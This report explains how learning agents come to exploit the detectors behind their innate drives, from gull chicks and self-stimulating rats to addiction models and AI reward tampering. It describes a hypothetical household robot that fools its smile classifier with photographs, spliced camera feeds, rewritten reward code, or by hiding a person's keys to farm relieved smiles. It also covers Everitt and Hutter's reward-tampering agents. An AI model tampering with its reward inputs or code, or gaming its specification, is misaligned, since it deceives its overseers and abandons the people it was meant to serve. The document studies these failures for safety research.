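# Agents that learn to exploit the detectors behind their innate drives

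## What does it mean to exploit the detector behind a drive?

An innate drive is a part of an agent's reward function (the rule that scores what happens to the agent) that evolution or a designer fixed in advance. Examples are "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good." Each drive works through a detector, a hard-coded mechanism whose output the drive turns into reward. The detector is meant to register some situation in the world, called the intended situation, but it responds to a cue that can occur without that situation. Detector exploitation is learned behaviour that triggers the detector without bringing about the intended situation. Drug use in people is a familiar example. Birds that prefer a painted dummy egg, which biologists call a supernormal stimulus, to their own eggs show the same gap between cue and situation.

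AI safety researchers study this problem because future artificial agents may have such drives, including social drives meant to make them care about people. If the detector behind a social drive registers smiles, an agent that learns and plans may come to care about the smiles themselves.

### Reward, value and planning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, the world changes, and the reward function returns a number, the reward. Over many steps the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward function is usually a tiny part of the program, but it determines what the rest of the program becomes good at. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, illustrates this in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by reinforcement learning. If the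 reward is +1 for a win at Othello and −1 for a loss, AlphaZero gets better and better at winning, but if the signs are swapped, the same program gets better and better at losing.

The agent also learns a value function, which estimates how much reward a situation or plan will lead to. The value function changes with experience and can rate a plan before anyone carries it out, whereas the reward function is fixed and scores only what has already happened. Their ratings sometimes differ. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of an addictive drug. A person's reward function would score the drug highly, but many people who know about addiction never try it, because their value function rates taking it as a bad plan and their choice follows the value function.

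Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the agent's own actions. These agents, called model-based, can plan. They use the model to predict the result of each candidate action, rate the results with their value function, and take the action with the best rating. An agent without a world model has to stumble on a way to exploit its detector and collect the reward before it can learn to repeat it. A planner may find one by using its model before ever trying it, though a planner that rates plans with a learned value function isn't necessarily aiming at reward itself.

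### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes thinks the human brain is a model-based reinforcement learner with two parts. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and by his count makes up more than nine tenths of the brain. It starts out producing noise and learns everything within a lifetime. It holds the world model and the value function. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, learns little. It holds the innate drives and sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to manage their reputations because similar learning machinery receives different rewards.

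Byrnes is interested in what he calls brain-like AGI, a future artificial general intelligence that would use the same kind of algorithm as the brain. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he argues that such a system's source code would have a "reward function slot" where its programmers could put anything they liked. They would have to put something there, because the learning algorithm supplies no aims of its own. MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own world model, would play random moves forever if its reward were always zero. Whatever the programmers write in the slot plays the role that hunger, pain and the social instincts play in people, which is why Byrnes treats innate drives and the reward function as one topic.

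The neuroscience is contested. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that the cortex has specialised modules built in, and Byrnes expects most of them to reject his picture. He also grants that neuroscientists disagree about whether "reinforcement learning" describes the brain, and attributes much of the disagreement to how broadly people define the term. A neuroscience and AI researcher who explains the theory sympathetically in the magazine Asterisk still says its details are far from validated. But little of what follows depends on the anatomy, because any agent that combines a world model learned from scratch with a reward function written beforehand has the same division and the same difficulty.

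### Why a drive needs a detector

Suppose a designer wants to reward an agent whenever its friend is happy. The agent may well form the concept "my friend is happy" as it learns. But it will store that concept as an unlabeled pattern of numbers, and the designer has to write the reward function before the pattern exists. The genome is in the same position. Asterisk gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The bad feeling comes largely from the Steering Subsystem, which contains nothing that represents "scientist" or "admire".

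So the hard-coded part needs its own senses, which must rely on cues simple enough to specify in advance. In mammals, one of these senses is the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the brainstem that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. A mouse has a circuit that responds to a dark blob expanding in the upper part of its view. The blob is usually a bird of prey, but the circuit detects only the blob.

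Byrnes gives the example of a big spider, which is bad for an animal whether the animal can see it or only has good reason to believe it is nearby. The genome can build a detector for the visible spider but not for the hidden one, since no pattern of light on the retina corresponds to "there is a spider behind me". If only the sight of a spider is punished, the animal can close its eyes and feel better, and it will learn that this works. Byrnes proposes that the brain also has learned predictors upstream of the reward signal. They train on the crude visual cue and learn the concepts associated with it, so that merely believing a spider is nearby can lead to real punishment. This extends the detector's reach considerably, but the brain still needs the detector because the predictors train on the crude cue.

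Programmers face the same limit whenever they write a penalty. Byrnes observes that a penalty for lying can only follow a lie that something detects, so in practice "negative reward for lying" is the same rule as "negative reward for getting caught lying", even though the first sounds like a good rule and the second sounds like a bad one.

### Five ways to a smile

Suppose a household robot has a camera, and a fixed classifier checks each frame, outputting 1 if it finds a smile and 0 otherwise. That output is the robot's reward. The designer meant the drive to reward the robot when someone nearby is pleased. The robot is hypothetical because direct experiments that give a model-based agent such a social drive appear to be scarce. It can collect its reward in at least five ways.

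1. It pleases the person. It brings tea, the person smiles, and the reward arrives along with the situation it stands for.
2. It holds a photograph of a smiling face in front of the camera. The photograph is a decoy, which means anything that fires the detector while the intended situation is absent. A nervous smile from someone the robot has frightened is a decoy too.
3. It splices a recording of a smile into the camera feed, so that the classifier reads a smile whatever is in the room. This is input tampering: the robot changes what the reward function reads and leaves the function itself intact.
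4. It rewrites the reward code so that every frame scores 1. This is function tampering.
5. It hides the person's keys, hands them back, collects the smile of relief, and hides the keys again. This is farming, the repetition of a genuinely rewarded event in a cycle that serves no purpose.

The line between the third case and the fourth comes from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, who built a small grid world for each. In both worlds an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and the designer wants diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. For function tampering the reward at each step is

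reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

where d should be +1 and r should be −1. The two weights start out wrong, so that rocks pay and diamonds cost. A visit to a "user" tile corrects them. But the weights also lie on the grid as tiles of their own, and each flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on it. An ordinary agent that finds the best policy for the reward it receives sets both weights to +1 and then delivers everything it can push, rocks included.

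In the input-tampering world, nobody can change the weights. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's latest view of the goal area, and the view covers only four tiles. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, which then moves with the agent like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four positions with fakes and then going to look at the goal area.

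The two worlds combine into one line. Write s for the state of the world, φ for the workings of the sensor and θ for the parameters of the reward code. Then

observed reward = R(O(s; φ); θ)

where O turns the state into a sensor reading and R turns the reading into a number. Function tampering changes θ. Input tampering changes φ. The photograph changes only s, by putting the world into a state that the classifier cannot tell from the intended one.

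Everitt and colleagues would draw that last boundary elsewhere. They count holding a picture before the camera as input tampering, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it. Their test is whether the agent has disturbed the relation between the reading and the features that matter for the task, and a photograph does disturb the relation between "smile in frame" and "pleased person". That definition is reasonable, but for drives it helps to treat decoys separately, because a robot can discover one by moving objects about, without having access to its own wiring or knowing that it has any.

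Tampering with the feed also has a drawback that the other methods may lack. If the robot steers by the same camera that supplies the classifier, a looped recording prevents it from seeing where it is going. Everitt and colleagues note that this need for good information reduces the incentive to tamper. If the reward function has a separate camera, the robot can tamper with that feed and still see to steer.

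Farming fits the definition of exploitation least well. Every smile is real and the classifier is right every time, so a better smile detector would not help. The problem is that the robot's total reward grows with each round, while the person would have been at least as well off if the robot had left the keys alone. Similarly, in a well-known case from a video game, an agent in a boat race kept circling one spot to collect an incidental reward and never headed for the finish line. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, cite this as an example of specification gaming, meaning that the agent found a flaw in the design of the reward function.

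### Uses of the word "wireheading"

The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Writers on AI have since defined it in different ways. Majha and colleagues define it as any corruption of the agent's internal structure that brings in maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal. An agent can do this by falsifying its observations, changing its reward function, overwriting the reward signal, or editing its own beliefs if the reward depends on them. They distinguish wireheading from specification gaming and conjecture that the two together account for every kind of misalignment. Byrnes, by contrast, treats wireheading as a special case of specification gaming.

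The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* defines wireheading most narrowly, as direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. This includes setting the reward register in a computer's memory and taking drugs that mimic dopamine, but not altering a sensor or rewriting the reward function. One commenter prefers to group all of these together, arguing that the same remedy works for them all. Everitt and colleagues mention the word in passing, using it for interference with the reward program's code or output.

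Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the robot with the spliced feed and still disagree about whether it has wireheaded. From here on, this report uses "wireheading" in a sense close to one that Everitt and colleagues mention, to mean exploitation by direct interference with the agent's own reward channel, either in the code that computes the reward or in the number it outputs. In this sense, the robot that rewrites its reward code is wireheading, but the robots with the photograph, the spliced feed and the keys are not.

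### Faulty detectors and exploited ones

Detectors can also misfire without being exploited. Suppose the robot rolls past a cushion with a curved seam, and it receives a reward because the classifier mistakes the seam for a mouth. This is a false positive, a fault in the classifier. But if learning then raises the value of being near the cushion, and a week later the robot spends its afternoons in front of it, turning it to catch the light, the robot is exploiting the detector. The classifier is making the same error as before, but the robot now behaves this way because doing so fires the detector.

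We can test whether the robot visits the cushion for the reward by repairing the classifier so that the cushion no longer triggers it, changing nothing else, and letting the robot keep learning. The visits should gradually stop if the reward was the reason, but they will continue if the robot had some other reason, such as dusting the cushion.

Definitions vary on whether the agent must also understand what it is doing. Majha and colleagues are mainly interested in wireheading that happens "intentionally", where exploiting the design is the rational choice for the agent. Everitt and colleagues set a weaker standard. In their causal terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. They leave open what kind of reasoning an agent needs to act on such a goal. The weaker standard suits drives better, because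 the cushion robot can learn by trial and error without any notion of a classifier. A planner may instead predict that the photograph will work before it has ever held one up. That counts too, since the plan comes from a world model and a value function that the agent learned.

An experimenter can't use the reward log to distinguish any of these cases from actually pleasing the person, because the tea and the photograph both appear in it as a row of ones. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs a true score, which measures whether the person is pleased without relying on the classifier. The agent neither sees this score nor receives it as reward.

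## How do animals and people exploit their own detectors?

The biologist Niko Tinbergen identified the cues that trigger animals' innate responses by building dummies that kept some features of the real thing and dropped others. This let him present a cue without the situation it normally signals.

Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on the parent's bill, and the parent then regurgitates food. Tinbergen and his colleagues compared how often chicks pecked at a real gull's head, an accurate three-dimensional wooden model of one, a bill alone, and a red knitting needle with three white bands. The chicks pecked at the head, the model and the bill alone at about the same rate, so the rest of the head apparently contributed little. They pecked at the needle more often than at any of the others.

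He did the same with plaster eggs of various sizes, colours and markings. Most birds preferred eggs that were larger, more saturated in colour and more boldly marked than their own. Songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples chose to sit on a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, which was so large that they kept sliding off. The effect also occurs in other animals and other behaviours. Male sticklebacks, small territorial fish, attacked wooden floats with red undersides, and attacked them harder than real rivals if the floats were redder than the rivals.

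These preferences suggest that the detectors respond to a few simple features, such as size, contrast and redness, and that a stronger feature gives a stronger response even beyond the natural range. Other species exploit this. A cuckoo chick's begging calls sound like a whole brood of reed warblers, and its foster parents work harder to feed it. But Holen and colleagues argued in 2001, from a mathematical model, that hosts should accept an exaggerated signal only below some threshold, because above it the exaggeration would reveal the parasite.

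Tinbergen's songbird responded to the polka-dotted egg he put in front of it as it would to any egg, but it hadn't learned to seek out dummies. His experiments show that decoys can trigger detectors, which is a precondition for detector exploitation. To exploit its detector, the bird would have to learn that such eggs are rewarding and go looking for more of them. People arguably do this with food. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett argues that junk food exaggerates cues of sugar, salt and fat that were once rare. People also learn where to buy it. But this is an interpretation of modern eating, and it is much harder to test than a preference for plaster eggs.

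### Rats that stimulated their own brains

Learning is central to the experiments behind the word "wireheading". In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner reported that electrical stimulation of certain brain regions could reward rats. They found this partly by luck. Olds recalled, in an account reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, that they had planned to study a midbrain area that controls sleep. A group at Yale had recently found a place where stimulation made animals avoid whatever brought it on, and Olds more or less expected the same result. He let a rat with an electrode in its brain roam an enclosure about five feet square and pressed a button to stimulate its brain whenever it approached one part of the enclosure, but the rat kept going back there.

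In later experiments each rat could switch on the current itself by pressing a pedal in its box. The current passed through a pair of silver electrodes deep in its brain, and pressing the pedal never brought any other reward. The rats had plenty of chances to discover the effect by accident, because they trod on the pedal whenever they looked out of the box's only opening. When the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. A rat whose pedal delivered a rewarding current pressed it 200 times or more in the first hour.

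Some of Olds's rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to a textbook illustration, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. Rats also crossed electrified grids to reach the lever, and put up with stronger shocks for stimulation than for food. When experimenters offered food and stimulation together for a limited time each day, rats gave up food to the point of starvation.

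The results depended heavily on where the electrode was. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, whereas rats with electrodes in the telencephalon, the forward part of the brain that includes the cortex, slowed sharply after four to eight hours. Even a one-second delay between the press and the current could reduce pressing. Animals that worked to switch the stimulation on would often also work to switch it off.

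This is wireheading in the narrow sense. The current bypasses the eyes, nose and tongue and acts on the circuits they normally feed, so the rat needs no decoy. But the experimenters provided the access, and the rat only had to learn that pressing was rewarding.

It's unclear whether the rats enjoyed it. One of the psychiatrist Robert Heath's patients, known as B-19, reported pleasure, alertness and warmth in 1972, and protested whenever he had to give up the stimulation device. But Redish (2021) notes in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that in Heath's earlier studies, the stimulation people worked hardest for was not always the most pleasant. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separated pleasure from reinforcement in rats by recording facial expressions of pleasure and disgust. Manipulating the neurotransmitter dopamine changed reinforcement but not the expressions, which did change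 when they manipulated opiate signals.

Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives "wanting" separately from "liking". *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes wanting, which they call incentive salience, as a magnet-like pull toward a reward and the cues that predict it. A rat could therefore press a lever thousands of times for something it barely likes. The definition of detector exploitation concerns only learned behaviour, so it applies whether or not the animal feels pleasure.

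### Redish's model of addiction

Many drugs also raise dopamine, and do so without surgery. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), modelled what this would do to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learner. His starting point was temporal-difference learning, a way of updating the value function, V, at every step. When the agent moves from situation k to situation l, it compares what happened with what it expected:

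δ = γ^d × [R(l) + V(l)] − V(k)

Here R(l) is the reward on arrival, d is the delay, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result δ is the prediction error, which is positive if things went better than expected. The agent then adds a fraction η of the error to its old estimate:

V(k) ← V(k) + η × δ

Once the estimate is right, δ is zero and learning stops. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that dopamine neurons fire in a burst when a reward is surprising, but not when a cue has already predicted it. Many neuroscientists therefore think these bursts carry δ.

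Redish assumed that cocaine produces a surge of dopamine, D, however well the agent has predicted the drug's effects. He replaced the error with

δ = max{ γ^d × [R(l) + V(l)] − V(k) + D(l), D(l) }

so that after a dose the error can never fall below D.

For example, suppose pressing a lever immediately delivers food with R = 1, nothing of value follows, and η is one half. Suppose another lever delivers a drug with the same R and D = 0.2. (Redish used 0.025 in his simulations, but a larger D shows the effect sooner.) Both values start at zero.

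| Press | Error, food | Value, food | Error, drug | Value, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.35 |

The value of the food lever levels off at 1, while the value of the drug lever keeps rising by 0.1 with every dose. After a hundred doses, the drug lever's value is 10.75, although each dose still brings a reward of only 1. This happens because the formula sets a minimum for the error. If D were added to the error with no minimum, it would act like extra reward, and the value would stop rising at 1.2.

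In the simulations, agents became more likely to choose the drug with experience, though they could still switch to an alternative reward if it was large enough. Raising the cost reduced drug choices less than choices of natural rewards. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated doses. When he made each dose slightly less effective than the last, the values stayed finite and the agents behaved much the same.

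Redish's account differs from the economists' theory of "rational addiction", in which users choose the drug because it is worth most to them, given how they weigh present and future. His agent eventually turns down larger rewards for a smaller one because its value estimate is wrong. The agent also differs from the household robot that rewrites its reward code, because the robot does receive more reward by its own measure, while the addicted agent only expects more.

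### Testing the model on rats

One prediction of Redish's model was that a trained animal should show two dopamine surges, one at the cue that comes before the drug and another at the drug itself. Experimenters observed both, but Redish reports that they appeared in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in reward, whereas his model has a single signal.

In 2010, Marks and colleagues tested whether every dose of cocaine adds to the learned value of the lever that delivers it. They trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should still have gained value, because even a small dose adds to it, but the rats' behaviour didn't fit this prediction.

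Several other tests used an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the same food, the rat learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. In Redish's model, a drug always produces an error of at least D, so blocking should fail and the rat should learn about the light too.

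Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested for blocking with cocaine and found that it occurred as usual. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, tested nicotine instead. They argued that nicotine was a fairer test because it increases bursts of dopamine firing, whereas cocaine slows the removal of dopamine and tends to inhibit firing. That may be right, but Redish had built his model on assumptions about cocaine.

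Jaffe and colleagues gave 134 male rats either food or nicotine as a reward. For ten days, some rats in each group received the reward together with a first cue, while the others received the cue and the reward at separate times. For four more days, all the rats received the reward with a second cue. The rats could then press two levers, one that only turned on the second cue and one that was inactive. The experimenters measured the share of all presses that went to the first lever, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

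Blocking occurred with food. The share was 0.59 in rats for which the first cue already predicted food and 0.69 in the others. With nicotine, the shares were 0.57 and 0.55, which shows no sign of blocking. But neither nicotine group had clearly learned to value the second cue, and blocking can't be detected when there is so little learning to prevent.

The evidence in the model's favour therefore comes mainly from the rats that responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. Their average share was 0.91 for the first cue and 0.74 for the second, and the drop was not statistically significant. With only seven of these rats, however, a real drop could easily have missed significance. Redish describes the result as exactly what his model predicted. Each rat in the experiment received only nicotine or only food, so the same high responders could not also have shown blocking with food, although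 Redish writes that they did.

Experimenters can also supply something close to D by stimulating dopamine neurons. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024), rats learned that two lights predicted two kinds of pellet. The experimenters then added sounds that carried no new information, and stimulated the neurons for one second as one of the rewards arrived. They did this as a check, since earlier experiments had shown that such stimulation can produce learning. Doubts about Redish's model are mostly about whether drugs supply an error that learning cannot cancel.

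Redish now regards addiction as a symptom with several possible causes rather than one. These causes are failures in decision-making, including bad habits, false beliefs about consequences and steep discounting of the future. He also emphasises that most animals that take drugs in experiments stop when the drugs become hard to get, and that only a minority will do almost anything for them.

### Addicted agents in the game Snake

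Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, carried Redish's idea over to artificial agents. They used Snake, a game in which a snake moves around a grid, grows when it eats, and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The longer it gets, the harder it is to steer. An ordinary seed gave a reward r and added one cell to the snake's length. A "drug" fruit gave k times that reward and added u cells. The agent used Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each situation, in this case

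value of eating the drug = k × r + γ × (value of what follows)

value of eating a seed = r + γ × (value of what follows)

Behzadan and colleagues called an agent addicted if it rated the drug higher overall even though the drug left it in a worse position afterwards. They looked for settings that would guarantee this. On an n × n board with a snake of starting length L, the snake can eat at most n² − L seeds. The drug's immediate bonus is therefore certain to outweigh any later loss if

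(k − 1) / γ > n² − L

They also required that a board filled by eating drugs should earn less than a board filled by eating seeds, which gives

k / u < 1

The experiments used an 8 × 8 board, a starting length of 4 and γ = 0.9. In the baseline, the drug gave no reward and no growth. The other two conditions used k = 1.5 with u = 4, and k = 6 with u = 8. Training ran for up to 22,000 iterations and was repeated 20 times. The baseline agents scored significantly higher than both groups that got rewards from the drug. Those two groups settled at mediocre scores and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but not significantly more.

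The paper describes the last run as meeting both conditions, but it doesn't meet the first. With k = 6, the left side of that condition is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. Meeting it would require k to exceed 55 and u to be larger still. Since the board has only 60 free cells at the start, a single drug would then nearly fill it. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so addiction could appear without it, but the experiment doesn't test the derivation.

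The definition also has a problem, because the value of eating the drug already includes the later loss. If the agent's estimates are accurate, choosing the higher value maximises discounted reward. The drug in Snake is also an ordinary large reward, with nothing corresponding to D, so learning can cancel its prediction error completely. The low scores are real, but Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents were stuck in a local optimum, which better exploration could fix. That is a common problem in reinforcement learning and quite different from Redish's mechanism.

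### Why most people don't wirehead

Few people who read about Olds's rats try to get brain electrodes themselves. Lack of access is the simplest explanation, though it can't be the whole one. Brain surgery is dangerous, and nobody sells it for this purpose. When one patient could stimulate her own brain at home, according to a case published in 1986, she spent entire days doing it, ignored her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on her finger from adjusting the current. But many people who could get addictive drugs don't take them, and most who do never become addicted.

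Byrnes points out that people can reject a plan to take addictive drugs because of their present values, and the same may be true of electrodes. If so, people should become less reluctant after trying either one, because the experience would change their values. The 1986 patient fits this prediction. Many people try a drug and then leave it alone, which fits less well unless a few doses change their values only slightly.

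Social consequences can also restrain use. Heavy users may lose jobs and friends, and the patient's family eventually stepped in. But other people can also encourage drug use, as in Redish's example of a teenager who starts smoking because he thinks it will make him attractive to girls.

Other drives also compete with the exploit, and the animal evidence for this is better. Rats will press a lever more times for a dose of cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener, when each is offered alone and the number of presses required keeps rising. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory gave the same rats a choice between the two, they reliably took the saccharin. Redish thinks that habit probably controls the pressing while planning controls the choice, and that the two systems value cocaine differently. People similarly choose cocaine less often when the alternative is a larger sum of money. However, a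 minority of rats still chose the cocaine, and the rats with electrodes gave up food even while starving. Competing drives seem to protect against moderately strong temptations better than against the strongest ones.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions. If people hold back because they lack access, demand should jump as soon as a safe, cheap electrode exists. If their present values hold them back, most people should refuse it until they have tried it. If the social consequences deter them, they should accept it when they can use it in secret. If other drives hold them back, lonely or deprived people should be the most eager to use it. No experiment has compared these predictions for brain stimulation in people, so human reluctance is weak evidence that an artificial agent would refuse.

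### Where the analogy with artificial agents fails

One of the clearest differences between artificial agents and animals or people is how easily they can reach their own detectors. A program that plays Snake cannot reach the code that computes its reward, so it is safer than a rat with an electrode in its brain. An agent that controls the computer it runs on might need only a few lines of code to trigger its reward, without surgery, a drug dealer or the disapproval of a family. If lack of access protects most people, that agent would not have the same protection.

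Brains also have physical limits that a program lacks unless someone writes them in. Receptors become less sensitive after repeated doses, and rats eventually collapse from exhaustion. Some drug-taking seems aimed at keeping a steady level of the drug in the body rather than getting as much as possible.

Ordinary programs are less vulnerable in another respect. An agent that raises its own reward from 1 to 100 will learn a higher value for doing so, but that value levels off with discounting. The value would rise endlessly, as it does in Redish's model, only if the agent interfered with the prediction error itself, which is a different part of the program.

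How an agent finds the exploit may matter most. Olds's rats stepped on the pedal by accident, and the Snake agents had to eat the fruit to learn how much reward it gave. People can refuse heroin without ever having tried it, or plan a robbery to pay for it. The learners in Redish's model and in Snake can't refuse an untried exploit or plan ahead to get one, because they have no world model.

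## When does a planning agent aim at the detector instead of what it stands for?

Suppose the household robot with the smile classifier has a world model. It has learned to please people, and then it works out that a photograph of a smiling face would also trigger the classifier. Whether it uses the photograph depends largely on how it scores its plans.

### Two ways to score a plan

A reward planner uses its world model to predict how much reward each plan will bring, and carries out the plan with the highest total. A value planner uses its world model to predict what will happen under each plan, then scores those events with its current value function. Two robots that plan in these different ways could make different choices even if they had the same beliefs about photographs and classifiers.

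The reward planner chooses the photograph as soon as its world model represents the detector well enough. Early in training, the model may contain only the rule that reward follows when people are pleased, so the planner predicts no reward from a photograph. Later, the model may include the fact that any image of a smile triggers the reward. The planner then predicts the same reward from the photograph as from a pleased person, for much less work. Because this change comes only from better predictions, this kind of agent becomes more likely to exploit its detector as it becomes more capable.

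The value planner can learn the same fact without changing its choice. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why by separating two learning algorithms. One updates the agent's beliefs from what it observes, and the other updates its desires from the rewards it receives. If someone learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, her beliefs change but her desires stay the same. If she tries a new activity and enjoys it, she wants to do it again. For the robot, "photographs trigger the classifier" is a belief, so it affects the robot's choice only if the robot already values something that photographs would bring about.

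People's refusal of addictive drugs can work the same way. Byrnes is confident that cocaine would give him intense feelings, but he finds the thought of taking it almost neutral.

A commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* draws the same contrast with a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever its camera sees rubbish. A reward planner destroys the camera. A value planner that wants less rubbish predicts that it would clean badly without the camera, so it leaves the camera alone. The commenter thinks value planning solves the problem, but another replies that it depends on what the value function contains. If programmers built the value function from a language model, it might give a high rating to typing a command that is supposed to make one feel amazingly good. A value planner could also have a reason to tamper if doing so would protect its present values from further updates.

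### The case against reward maximisers

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, formalise the argument about reward planners. Their example is a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward whatever happens on the board. They call this wireheading, using the word broadly enough to include input tampering.

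They distinguish the reward that the judge of the game sends out, which they call the inner reward, from the reward that reaches the agent:

received reward = d(inner reward)

Here d stands for whatever happens to the signal on the way. Normally d leaves the number unchanged, but once the program has altered its sensor, d returns 1 for every input. The agent sees only the received reward. Everitt and Hutter then define two agents, which score an action a as follows:

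reward agent: sum over s and r of P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r

utility agent: sum over s of P(s | a) × u(s)

P(s | a) is the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, P(r | s) is its probability of receiving reward r in that state, and u(s) is the value a fixed utility function assigns to that state. If the program expects to win 70 per cent of its games and lose the rest, honest play scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for both agents. Tampering scores 1 for the reward agent but adds nothing to the utility agent's score, because altering a sensor doesn't change the position on the chessboard.

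The argument needs only an agent that can reach its sensor, can predict the result, and chooses by predicted reward. It makes no claim about psychology or about how the agent was trained. Everitt and Hutter compare their two agents to people offered the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users the most pleasant delusions but leaves them useless to the real world. The reward agent would enter the machine, and the utility agent would not.

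But somebody has to write the utility agent's u in terms of the agent's own internal representation of the world. For the robot, that means finding the unlabeled pattern that stands for "person pleased". Everitt and Hutter show that the problem returns if the agent instead learns u from its rewards in the simplest way. Such an agent treats each reward as evidence about what is truly valuable. If it receives reward r in state s, it discards every utility function that doesn't give s the value r. It can therefore predict that once it has tampered with its sensor and received a 1, it will believe the tampered state is worth 1, so it scores tampering at 1 before it acts, as the reward agent does.

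This agent goes wrong because it scores a plan by the values it expects to hold afterwards, whereas a value planner uses the values it holds now. One proposed remedy, current-reward-function optimisation, is also based on scoring plans by current values.

### A worked example

The value planner's current values come from past rewards, though, and they can change. A made-up numerical example is enough to show how, but there appear to be few direct experiments on this process.

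Suppose the robot's value function is a weighted sum of two features, "person pleased" and "smile visible". In training, the two always occurred together and the reward was always 1, so the data only require the weights to sum to 1. If both weights start at zero and are updated at the same rate, each ends up at 0.5. Pleasing someone carries an effort penalty of 0.4, and holding up a photograph carries a penalty of 0.05.

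| | Pleasing the person | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by present values | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.60 | 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 |
| Scored by predicted reward | 1 − 0.4 = 0.60 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |

The reward planner holds up the photograph, while the value planner makes tea even though it knows that the photograph would bring the full reward for an eighth of the effort.

Both of the value planner's options include a visible smile, so the weight on smiles cancels out of the comparison. The planner chooses the photograph only if the weight on "person pleased" drops below 0.35, the effort that the photograph saves (0.4 − 0.05).

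Now let the robot meet a photograph and a pleased person alternately, with a reward of 1 each time. After each meeting it compares the reward with its prediction and adjusts the weight of every feature that was present:

new weight = old weight + 0.2 × (reward − prediction)

The robot predicts 0.5 at the first photograph and receives 1, so the weight on "smile visible" rises to 0.6. The next pleased person shows both features, so the robot predicts 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. It receives 1 and lowers both weights by 0.02. Six such rounds give these results.

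| Rounds | Weight, person pleased | Weight, smile visible | Score, pleasing | Score, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.580 | 0.660 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.635 | 0.686 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 0.419 | 0.676 | 0.696 | 0.626 |
| 4 | 0.387 | 0.709 | 0.696 | 0.659 |
| 5 | 0.356 | 0.736 | 0.693 | 0.686 |
| 6 | 0.327 | 0.760 | 0.687 | 0.710 |

After the sixth round the robot prefers the photograph. A pleased person always brought a reward of 1, but the weight on "person pleased" fell because the robot had come to expect more than 1 from a pleased person with a visible smile, and the correction lowered the weights on both features. If the rounds continued, the weight on "person pleased" would approach 0 and the weight on "smile visible" would approach 1. Pleasing would then score 0.60 and the photograph 0.95, the same scores that the reward planner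 gave them at the start, so with enough experience of the decoy the two planners make the same choice.

Photographs alone raise the weight on smiles but leave the other weight at 0.5, so the robot would still prefer to please people. Its preference changes when it goes back to people and finds them less rewarding than it now expects.

If the robot always takes the option with the highest score, and nothing else puts a photograph in front of it, none of this happens. It pleases people, predicts a reward of 1, and receives 1, so it has no error to learn from and its weights stay at 0.5 indefinitely.

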